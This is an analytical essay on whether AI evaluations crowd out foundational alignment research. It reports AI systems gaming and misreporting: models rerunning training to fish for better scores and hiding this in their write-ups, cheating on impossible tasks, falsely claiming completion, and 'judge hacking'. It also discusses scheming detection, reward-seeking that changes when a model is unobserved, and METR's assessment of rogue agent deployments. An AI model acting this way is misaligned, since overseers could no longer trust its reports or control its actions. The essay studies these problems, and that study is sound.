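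### Will lessons from weak models carry over?

Some commenters on *PSA* doubted that methods developed on weak models would work on superintelligent ones. One pointed out that researchers cannot use trial and error on a superintelligent system if the first serious error kills everyone. The commenter admitted that theory without experiments has a poor record, but preferred a method that probably won't work to one that requires building the dangerous system first.

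The July 2026 study gives this worry some support. A model that seeks reward and correctly guesses what its grader wants will get high scores, so more training may not remove its reward-seeking. The model might behave differently when it thinks nobody can grade it. Testing helped reveal this danger, but passing a test would not prove that a developer had fixed it.

Commenters also argued about whether earlier sciences began with theory or experiment. One said that almost all sciences grew out of trial and error, and others offered general relativity and stealth aircraft as counterexamples. The discussion of early nuclear reactors is more useful, because reactors needed both theory and experiment. Physicists knew from theory that a chain reaction would grow exponentially if each fission caused more than one further fission on average. They could not calculate that average from first principles,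 so they had to measure it in experimental piles of uranium.

Alignment researchers do not yet have a measure that keeps its meaning as models improve. They can measure how often a model cheats on a task, but they cannot say what rate in today's models would indicate that a much stronger system will be dangerous. Foundational research could make evaluations far more informative by finding such a measure, but it is less clear that running more evaluations would help researchers find it.

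### Do evaluations get in the way of regulation?

The ControlAI adviser's complaint in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* is about regulation, not research. In its published strategy, Apollo assumed that regulations would require outside audits and action on worrying results. The adviser says no such regulations exist, so evaluators are preparing evidence for a system that hasn't been built. The adviser also objects that people who fear extinction can take a job at an evaluator instead of voicing that fear publicly.

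The adviser also objects that evaluators look for evidence that a model is dangerous, when companies should have to prove that their research is safe before they continue it. Evaluators depend on companies for access and share staff with them, which makes it harder for evaluators to demand such proof.

One commenter replied that the European Union, New York and California already have such laws, and compared AI to medicine. The United States only began requiring drug companies to prove that their products worked in 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public disaster. Evaluations might help governments gain similar powers over AI.

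Even if the adviser is right, the loss is to campaigning, because someone who would otherwise lobby legislators is unlikely to spend that time on ARC's mathematics instead. Evaluations could be bad for regulation and good for alignment research, or the reverse.

### Do companies act on the results?

If evaluations prevented dangerous releases, they might be worth doing even if they taught researchers nothing. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that companies respond to evaluations. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that governments, academics and evaluators published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 findings as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or at an identifiable company, and 179 of these met their criteria for a significant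 risk.

The researchers found no specific and proportionate response for 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action. This broadly supports the ControlAI adviser's view that evaluations have rarely forced companies to do anything.

However, the study counted a response only if the company had publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding, so a company that quietly fixed a problem would count as having done nothing. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The study is good evidence that outsiders usually cannot tell whether an evaluation made a difference, but weaker evidence that it made none.

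Leicht worries that evaluation results do lasting harm when nobody acts on them, because each worrying report followed by a normal release makes the next one easier to ignore. Results rarely lead to a visible response, which also weakens the case for researchers to delay other work for urgent testing.

### What would separate a complement from a substitute?

An evaluation takes researchers' time away from long-term research, but it may also attract money to hire more researchers and may reveal something that makes their work more productive. Suppose an evaluation takes 12 person-weeks from a research team and brings in enough money for five more person-weeks of research. It helps long-term research overall only if what the team learns is worth more than the seven person-weeks lost.

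Researchers could test this by comparing an independent evaluator's long-term research output after busy and quiet periods of model releases, since the evaluator does not choose when companies launch their models. They would need to follow the output for perhaps two years, because more than a year passed between METR's report on o3 and the July 2026 study. If long-term output fell after busy periods and never caught up, that would suggest evaluation is a substitute for long-term research. If it fell briefly and then rose above its earlier level, with new projects that built on the test results, that would suggest evaluation complements it.

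The comparison would need separate counts of foundational and incremental research, because growth in one could hide a decline in the other. It would also need a group without release duties, such as ARC, to allow for changes that affect the whole field. It should also include a check on whether new projects used the evaluators' findings, since researchers can study a new model even if no one evaluates it.

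METR's move away from evaluating individual models is a small, imperfect test of whether those evaluations crowd out foundational alignment research. Its progress report for March to June lists no foundational alignment project, so METR seems to have put the freed-up effort mainly into other kinds of evaluation.

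## Is there still time for foundational research to pay off?

Displacing foundational research does no harm if the results would have come too late for anyone to use. Some forecasters now expect AI to be better than people at AI research within about a year. A theorist who believes them has a good reason to drop a five-year problem and help test the next model, unless AI can speed up her own work too.

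### The argument from short timelines

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

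Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, an AI-driven speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance of happening by November under even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. That is a good reason to take fast progress seriously, but also not to rely too heavily on the revised forecast. The estimate is also loose, since METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

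Foundational alignment research may need to pay off before AI is superintelligent. Clark argues in *Import AI 461* that the failures of current models are more or less tolerable because people can observe them and work on them, but that developers need better alignment techniques before AI systems start building their own successors. Theories developed after companies have handed over their research to AI systems may have little influence on what gets built.

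Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they want a pause or a substantial slowdown, which would also give long research programmes more time. They do not conclude that everyone should work on current models.

### What an uncertain deadline does to a five-year project

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the chance that there is still time halves every three years. After *t* years it is 2^(−*t*/3), so a five-year project finishes in time with probability 0.32. If AI doubles the speed of the work, the project takes two and a half years and the probability rises to 0.56. If there is no speedup and the theorist spends half her time on evaluations, the project takes ten years and the probability falls to 0.10.

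The table repeats the calculation for other halving times.

| The chance of still having time halves every | Double speed (2.5 years) | Normal speed (5 years) | Half her time on evaluations (10 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 3 years | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 15 years | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

Evaluations reduce the project's chance of finishing in time by 3 percentage points in the top row, 22 in the middle row and 16 in the bottom row. Someone who is confident that AI will transform the world next year therefore has little reason to worry about crowding out, which does the most damage when a project has a roughly even chance of finishing in time.

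The theorist could instead spend those five years on five one-year projects. With a three-year halving time, she would finish an average of 2.6 of them in time. Her long project would have to be worth more than eight short ones to be the better choice, compared with five if there were no deadline. That is a demanding standard, but a theory that works on much more capable systems could meet it if the short projects only help with models that will soon be obsolete.

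Faster research may not improve her chances if AI also brings dangerous systems sooner. If her work doubles in speed but the halving time drops from three years to 18 months, the probability goes back to 0.32. Her chances improve only if AI speeds up alignment theory more than it speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems.

### How much of the research can AI do?

AI's most impressive progress has been in mathematics, where it settled major open problems in 2026. Resolution, a new theory group that launched as Sequent, cites the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerned how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This progress is encouraging for groups like ARC, whose matching sampling principle is also a mathematical conjecture. But somebody has to state a conjecture before an AI can prove or disprove it, and Resolution suggests that choosing good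 definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

The best evidence that AI can help with experimental work comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). *TasteVal* tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The models only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one chip. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same rules, and the best human attempt was the baseline.

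Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, about 32 times as much.

The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. This figure is probably more relevant to foundational research, which depends more on better ideas than on reaching ordinary ones faster. Jaffe and Sherburn used another model to classify 540 of the AI submissions by novelty, and none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. Neither did the human experts' submissions, so the test may have been too short to show whether people are more inventive.

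The problems also came with a clear score, which alignment theory lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their results into an existing forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, but the same evidence that AI could speed up the theorist's research also suggests that she has less time to do it.

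*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to train a model. It compared their methods with a recent human one, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the human method or had internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

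Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A researcher using these models would have had to check everything they reported, which would have taken up some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

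Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned the human method during training, but they still failed to match it. This suggests that they had difficulty carrying out ideas, not only coming up with them. But Epoch AI tested only one innovation, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have.

The two tests are compatible, because a model could do well on TasteVal by combining known techniques skilfully, whereas Epoch AI asked for a new technique. *TasteVal* kept its final test data hidden and used prompts designed to discourage cheating. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticises benchmarks of automated research more generally, for mostly covering narrow tasks on which success is easy to verify.

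AI models seem particularly weak at choosing what to study. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. The test used only 92 pairs, so the 95% margin of error on Fable 5's score is about ten points either way, and it may have done little better than guessing. The researchers could also be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

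In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar pattern in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

### Would anyone notice the mistakes?

Resolution is betting that theory makes automated research easier to check. An AI that runs thousands of experiments will produce many results that only look like progress. A theory predicts what should happen in new experiments, so a false result has to pass both a theoretical and an experimental check. If each check missed one in five false results, and their errors were independent, the two together would miss one in 25.

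Resolution hopes to prove, under simplified assumptions, that a training method such as debate would reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. Researchers would then try to make real training resemble those assumptions as closely as possible. Resolution does not expect to prove that a real neural network is safe. Even a correct proof would leave some doubt about the real system, so it also wants experiments.

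*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a programme could go wrong without anyone noticing, even if the AI is not trying to sabotage it. Two of the paper's four authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, are founders of Resolution, so the people making the bet know the objections well.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks from "fuzzy" ones. On crisp tasks, experts can agree on whether the work is right, such as whether a proof is correct or a program works. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what an experiment on today's models implies about a more capable one, are much harder to judge, and people may make systematic mistakes about them. An AI that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes its judges overlook.

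An AI may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being evaluated. More obvious failures are already common. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples.

Even correct studies can be misleading in combination if they share an assumption. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies look for evidence of it. Each would find nothing if the model were not scheming, and would miss the scheming half the time if it were. If the studies are independent and all ten find nothing, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten depend on the same false assumption and would find nothing even if the model were scheming, the chance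 of scheming falls only to about 9%. AI researchers that are copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions.

In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes like these. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them otherwise. In alignment, though, people might discover a mistake only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

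These objections weaken Resolution's argument but don't defeat it. Proofs are among the easiest kinds of research to check, so automation probably suits theory better than it suits many other kinds of alignment work. But deciding whether a theorem's assumptions describe a real model still takes judgement. Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time. Boaz Barak is also cautious in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. He expects AI to help with alignment experiments but not to be a "magic bullet", and says waiting for it would be dangerous because companies will keep using models for riskier work in the meantime.

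### Planning for both early and late arrival

People can plan for more than one date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that experts disagree so much that everyone should take a wide range of dates seriously. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a century. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, which is close to the bottom row of the table above.

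Ord lists foundational research among the projects that take several years to pay off but can then be extremely valuable. He agrees that society should prepare more for the early arrival of advanced AI than the probabilities alone suggest, because that is when it would be least ready. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk focus heavily on early arrival, and may even be betting on it. If advanced AI takes longer, work tailored to today's models and companies will lose much of its value.

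Ord wrote this in March 2026, eight months before Lifland and colleagues brought their forecast forward. In an interview that August, which Wiblin summarised, Ord accepted that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced mix of projects.

The best mix may differ between researchers and funders. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a rough research note, suggests that experienced people who can start immediately should focus on scenarios where advanced AI arrives early, because they can probably do more to reduce the risk of an AI takeover in those. It advises funders to plan for dates closer to 2035, since they need time to spend large sums well. These recommendations are hard to combine for foundational research, because a ten-year programme needs experienced people to run it. The note also warns that some long-term work loses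 value if people postpone it.

A long project may also be useful before it is finished. If AI is good at proving theorems and bad at deciding which ones matter, a theorist who spends two years stating a problem precisely may have done the part AI could not. With a three-year halving time, she has a 63% chance of finishing that part in time. AI could then attempt the proof much faster than she would have.

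### If evaluation gets faster as well

Automation could also reduce how much of researchers' time evaluators need. Bowkis and colleagues list red teaming and designing evaluations among the empirical tasks that AI agents could do at the start of an automated programme. Jaffe and Sherburn have already used a model to search every run for cheating, and then personally checked the submissions it flagged.

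The hypothetical team from earlier has 460 person-weeks a year and spends 360 of them testing thirty models. If AI doubles the speed of its foundational research, the team can do as much in the remaining 100 weeks as it used to do in 200. If AI instead halves the time each evaluation takes, the team has 280 weeks left for research. For a team that spends this much of its time on evaluation, speeding up evaluation would help foundational research more than speeding up the research itself.

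That gain would disappear if companies also released twice as many models. Evaluations also may not get much quicker. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. And if AI-written tests contain the hidden mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues expect, alignment researchers will still have to check those tests.

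## Does a separate organisation or budget protect foundational research?

If managers keep moving theorists to urgent work, the obvious remedy is ring-fencing, which means reserving staff, money or computing power for one purpose so that nobody can move it to another. Intelligence agencies did this with separate units, which gave analysts more time but were easy to close. Of four recent cases in AI safety, the one at OpenAI clearly failed, and none of the others has clearly succeeded yet.

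### ARC and its evaluators part ways

METR began inside ARC as a small team called ARC Evals. The team tested whether models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could survive on their own by obtaining money, running on a rented server and making copies of themselves. The tests took a lot of human labour. For instance, when a model tried to send an email, the team intercepted it and a researcher wrote the reply.

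ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it became METR on 4 December. METR said it left because its "incubation period" at ARC was ending. Nothing in this suggests that the theorists' research needed protection from evaluation work. ARC Evals had already described its project as "largely siloed from ARC's other work", so the theorists probably did little testing even before the split.

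Paul Christiano, who ran ARC and also advised the evaluators, had the most to gain from METR's separation from ARC. METR posted 14 updates between January and early November 2026, and eight assessed a particular company's model, risk report or monitoring system. If METR were still part of ARC, Christiano would be responsible for all that work while trying to lead a theory programme.

But a separate organisation did not stop Christiano from taking urgent work elsewhere. He headed AI safety at the US government's evaluator before returning to ARC. In *Returning to ARC*, he says he is passing up many other options to lead the group. He still spends some time advising governments and AI developers, and may do more of that later.

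The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still a tiny theory group after three years of separation from METR. It paused hiring for its theory team in January 2024, a month after METR became independent. The 2025 headcount listed four staff at ARC, and ARC's *Full-time researchers* now lists five, including Christiano. METR had 31 people in the same headcount, and it raised about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR did not necessarily grow at ARC's expense, since many of its engineers would not otherwise have done ARC's mathematics.

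The theorists seem to have used the time well. After the split, they published research on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. In 2025, one researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that its theoretical progress was the fastest they had seen since first interning there in 2022. ARC has since developed fairly general estimation methods and launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for simple random networks, which gives outsiders a way to check them.

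Christiano now expects ARC to grow rapidly. He is hiring a chief of staff to take over everything except research direction, and an engineer to automate as much of the research as possible. He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. That is unusually soon for foundational research, and finding out would free the staff for other work.

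### OpenAI's promised 20%

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. The team's goal, quoted in Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, was to solve the "core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

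*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received close to the promised 20%. Six people who knew the team's work told Kahn that it received much less, through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. The team could request extra chips between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to the report. However, Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so the main claim has good support.

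OpenAI had also never settled what the promise meant. One source told Kahn that it could mean 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years with most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have kept the promise while giving the team almost nothing until 2026.

Even on the most generous reading, OpenAI's promise covered a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. A fixed amount like this becomes a smaller share of a company's resources as the company grows. If OpenAI's total computing power had doubled every year from then on, the promised amount would have been only 2.5% of the total after three years.

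The team also lost Sutskever, its most powerful supporter. In November 2023, he voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Kahn's sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November, while another said it had been bad from the start.

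The team still published a paper that December on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. But Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after the launch. OpenAI disbanded the team and told its roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other jobs in the company. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would merge the team into its broader research, so some projects may have continued.

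In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that eight more researchers had left OpenAI, including John Schulman, another co-founder, and that about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left within a few months.

Product launches seem to have limited both the Superalignment team's work and safety testing at OpenAI, so evaluations were probably not why the team lacked resources. Leike blamed "shiny products", and OpenAI's testers were short of time too, with reportedly nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. If OpenAI had been sacrificing long-term research for testing, it would have made sense to give the testers longer.

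Evaluation did become more prominent afterwards. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike by calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories of how to make later ones safe. So testing may have replaced foundational research at OpenAI without having caused its decline.

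### Paying researchers somewhere else

AISI instead paid outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists. By February 2026, the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

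UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and the fund supported 60, or about one in 13. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and totalled £27 million, an average of £450,000. The UK government said Amazon's cloud business would also provide up to £5 million in computing credits.

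AISI picked out three projects to show the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget.
- Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

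All three could plausibly count as foundational, but AISI chose them as illustrations, so they may not be typical. The fund also did not reserve its money for foundational work. *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's call for applications, listed two priority questions, one of which was how to stop an AI system from doing harm even when it tries to. Research on controlling today's models would fit that question well.

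The grants were also short for foundational research. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if AISI pays for them. These are not strict limits, but the money could not cover a full four-year PhD. Funders normally pay monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. If a project cannot be completed, funders may end the grant or ask for some of the money back unless there is a good reason.

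This is close to the opposite of the contract Manso recommends for exploration, in which the funder tolerates early failure and commits in advance. AISI told applicants it did not favour immediate over long-term impact, or experiments over theory. But a mathematician who needs three years to find out whether an idea works would struggle to write monthly milestones for it, and would probably propose something safer.

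Running the fund also took up the institute's own researchers' time. A "research sponsor" spent several weeks helping each shortlisted applicant improve the proposal, and monitoring typically includes a monthly call, which would be 720 calls a year for 60 projects. The grantees mostly work for universities and other outside bodies, so AISI cannot ask them to drop their research to test a new model. Few of them would otherwise have been testing models, so the fund mainly increased the supply of alignment researchers instead of protecting existing ones.

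In February 2026, UK AISI said applications for the second round would open that summer. On its website for *The Alignment Project*, it now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The site gives no explanation for the change, but one possible reason is that several of the people who ran the first round left in the meantime.

### Resolution

Resolution's founders announced it on 10 June 2026, under the name Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came from AISI. The other founders came from Timaeus, a research group that studies alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to join Timaeus. More researchers from both groups have since joined Resolution.

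Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. Even 40 would be more than three times the 12 theorists in the 2025 headcount, although Resolution will also hire engineers.

A few research directors, all reporting to Irving, will each run an area, such as debate or learning theory, with substantial freedom over its direction, culture and hiring. This is meant to keep the focus of a small team while letting the areas help one another. For instance, debate is useless if the safe outcome exists in theory but practical training never reaches it, and learning theory might show whether training can reach it. Resolution points out that separate organisations that exchange ideas only every six months will have few exchanges if superintelligence is a few years away.

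Resolution's money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, which is providing a base of $108 million and another $52 million if Resolution hires successfully and needs the computing power. At the $500,000 per researcher per year assumed earlier, 60 staff would cost $30 million a year. The base would last about three and a half years, and the full grant a little over five. Heavy use of AI models could make the money run out sooner.

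Those conditions suit foundational research better than monthly milestones do, because Resolution does not automatically lose the money if a research idea fails. The grant, the largest known for alignment theory, also took only six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, even though AI safety grantmakers may be overworked.

One of Resolution's two main reasons for staying outside the AI companies is that "We might need to yell". If it finds only obstacles to alignment, it can be louder about them from outside. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also values this independence. OpenAI's history supports the argument. In 2024, OpenAI threatened in its standard exit agreement to take back former employees' shares if they criticised the company, although Altman said it had never enforced this and would change it.

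The second reason is that Resolution thinks safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. It argues that a researcher who joins a company with a promise of freedom might still find it "difficult to escape the draw towards urgent pre-ASI safety work", meaning work on the systems that come before artificial superintelligence (ASI).

Resolution expects to face the same problem itself. It plans to make pursuing many different approaches part of its culture from the start, and to support other independent groups. That is a fairly weak safeguard, because a culture can change as an organisation grows, and Resolution's launch post sets no minimum share of staff time or money for long-term work. The directors' autonomy may help more, since a learning theorist's manager can refuse to lend her to another team.

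Some of the pull towards existing language models will also be welcome, because Resolution hopes to apply ideas from ambitious research programmes to them. Its early research posts, which include *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, cover experiments as well as theory. One reported that training models on debate games made their proposals more accurate but also led to "judge hacking", in which the models exploit weaknesses in the judge. It is too early to tell whether experiments like this will support theoretical work on debate at Resolution or gradually replace it.

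### What happened at AISI?

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving says he was leaving for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco area. He calls the institute his favourite job to date and is staying on as an adviser. His account does not support treating the departures as evidence that theorists could not get their work done inside an evaluator.

Irving gives a rare estimate of how his time changed. When he joined, about 80% of his technical advice was on one subject, safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. By the end, only 20% was focused on one subject, alignment, and the other 80% was spread across most of the institute's research teams. Herbert Simon predicted roughly this for good planners, because everyone else in an organisation wants to consult them. But Irving was chief scientist, so advising other teams was his job, and he says he enjoyed the variety.

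It is unclear what remains of the alignment team. UK AISI's advertisement *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* shows that its Red Team was recruiting alignment researchers in March 2026, but that was before Resolution launched. There seems to be no public account of whether the institute has replaced the people who left. It still does incremental work, including the October investigation of Mythos 5, but its foundational work may have shrunk a good deal. If so, part of Resolution's growth was a transfer from one employer to another.

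Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers who could found new groups are scarce, and that it may make the shortage worse by recruiting them. It also does not plan to take on people who still need a lot of mentoring, so they will have to learn elsewhere, possibly from groups that have just lost their senior staff to Resolution. It hopes to offset some of the harm by passing on part of its grant and working with organisations that train researchers.

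### Who can take the resources back?

The four cases differ most in who controls the researchers and what they need.

| Case | Who could move researchers to release work? | Resources reserved | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Only ARC, which does no release testing | No formal reserve | Open-ended |
| Superalignment | OpenAI's managers | A fifth of July 2023 computing power, with no agreed way to count it | Four years promised, ended after ten months |
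| Alignment Project | The grantees' own employers | Individual grants under signed agreements | Usually 6–24 months |
| Resolution | Only Resolution | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions | No public end date |

OpenAI made the most specific promise about foundational research but fell furthest short of keeping it. The company controlled the chips and had other profitable uses for them, so it could break the promise gradually by refusing individual requests. A contract for a stated number of chips each month would have made the first refusal an obvious breach. The team might still have lost its computing power, but OpenAI would have had to admit breaking its commitment.

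ARC has been easier to protect partly because its five theorists work mostly on paper and small networks, so they don't compete with product launches for chips. The Superalignment team published some research with the computing power it had, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Separating staff may therefore be enough to protect mathematical work, but large experiments also need guaranteed computing power.

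Resolution needs a lot of computing power but has its own money to pay for it. Its funder, Coefficient Giving, has no AI product to launch, so it is much less likely than OpenAI to want the resources back. Still, relying on a single funder is risky, as relying on Sutskever was for the Superalignment team. Resolution wants more funders, and expects a great deal of new philanthropy from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who profit when Anthropic goes public. Those donors would have ties to companies that Resolution may one day need to criticise publicly.

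### What separation costs

An independent group may have trouble getting access to the internals of the latest models. Companies may not want to share their best models with a group whose security is weak, and sometimes they need somebody else's permission to share them at all. Resolution wants to be large partly to spread the cost of good security over many projects. The concern about security is realistic, since METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

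Researchers who moved from AISI to Resolution may have given up some access to models, since AISI advertises "priority access to top models". Resolution would like to share its automation tools with smaller groups, but is not sure how much it can share while protecting a company's unreleased model.

Resolution's need for access to unreleased models may also limit how freely it can criticise the companies that build them. Independent evaluators already feel they have to stay on good terms with these companies, and a theory group that depends on an unreleased model would have the same reason to hold back. ARC's mathematicians can speak more freely because they can do most of their work without such a model.

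Irving used to think most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a company because of the access it gave researchers. He now calls that "a bad take" and says he had underestimated how much independent researchers can do. He still thinks companies are the easiest place for some work, such as full-scale training experiments or studying the internals of the most capable models. Resolution does not plan any large training runs.

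Theorists who work without real models can also reach wrong conclusions. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that by ruling out methods on paper, it could miss some that work only because of the structure of realistic models. Experiments might reveal that structure, but often only a company can supply the models. Apollo Research's study of reward-seeking, for example, depended on unreleased versions of o3. A theory group without a company as a partner would have to wait for someone else to run the experiment.

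## Can evaluation take less of researchers' time?

Evaluations would crowd out less foundational research if they needed fewer researchers. Evaluators could assess models less often, ask each one fewer questions or automate more of the work. They have started to do all three, but the savings in computing are better documented than the savings in researchers' time.

### Assessing a company instead of a model

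METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes a plan to assess each AI company as a whole at regular intervals, then combine the results into a judgement about the industry. The first result was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May and covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. The work had four steps:

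1. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. It also told METR how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report on all four, which they had no right to block.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to shut down. According to METR's *Progress Report March - June* (2026), periodic assessments like this look "much more promising" for judging misalignment risk than assessing one model at release. A company's own agents can do harm before the public sees them, and METR had enough access to reach a conclusion without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

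The main benefit for foundational research is a predictable schedule. The number of assessments no longer rises with the number of releases, and the evaluator can choose the dates months ahead. A theorist who agrees to help would know when she could return to her own work.

It is less clear that the new format takes less work. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including working out how to imitate sunlight. In November 2025, it said it could use about $5 million for risk assessment in 2026. At the $500,000 per researcher per year assumed earlier, that would pay for ten people, or 460 person-weeks, compared with the 360 that the hypothetical team spends testing thirty models. The comparison is very rough, because the $5 million was a fundraising target and the team is hypothetical, but it gives no reason to expect a large saving.

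Company-wide assessments also can't replace all testing at release. They cover what a company's own agents might do, so somebody still has to check whether a new model would help the public make weapons or break into computers. And if METR examined one month in every six, a company could build and release a model between assessments. METR lists a second exercise for August to October 2026, and it published a separate evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 during those months.

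Some newer assessments go much deeper. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that some of her colleagues at METR had spent "the last few months" investigating how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. In the resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers, but they also prevent alignment researchers elsewhere from building on that evidence.

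Evaluators can spend much less time if they check the company's own work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on a report that Anthropic had written, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". But the company's safety team still has to produce the evidence, so such reviews would do little to reduce crowding out if it happens mostly inside companies.

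### Asking fewer questions

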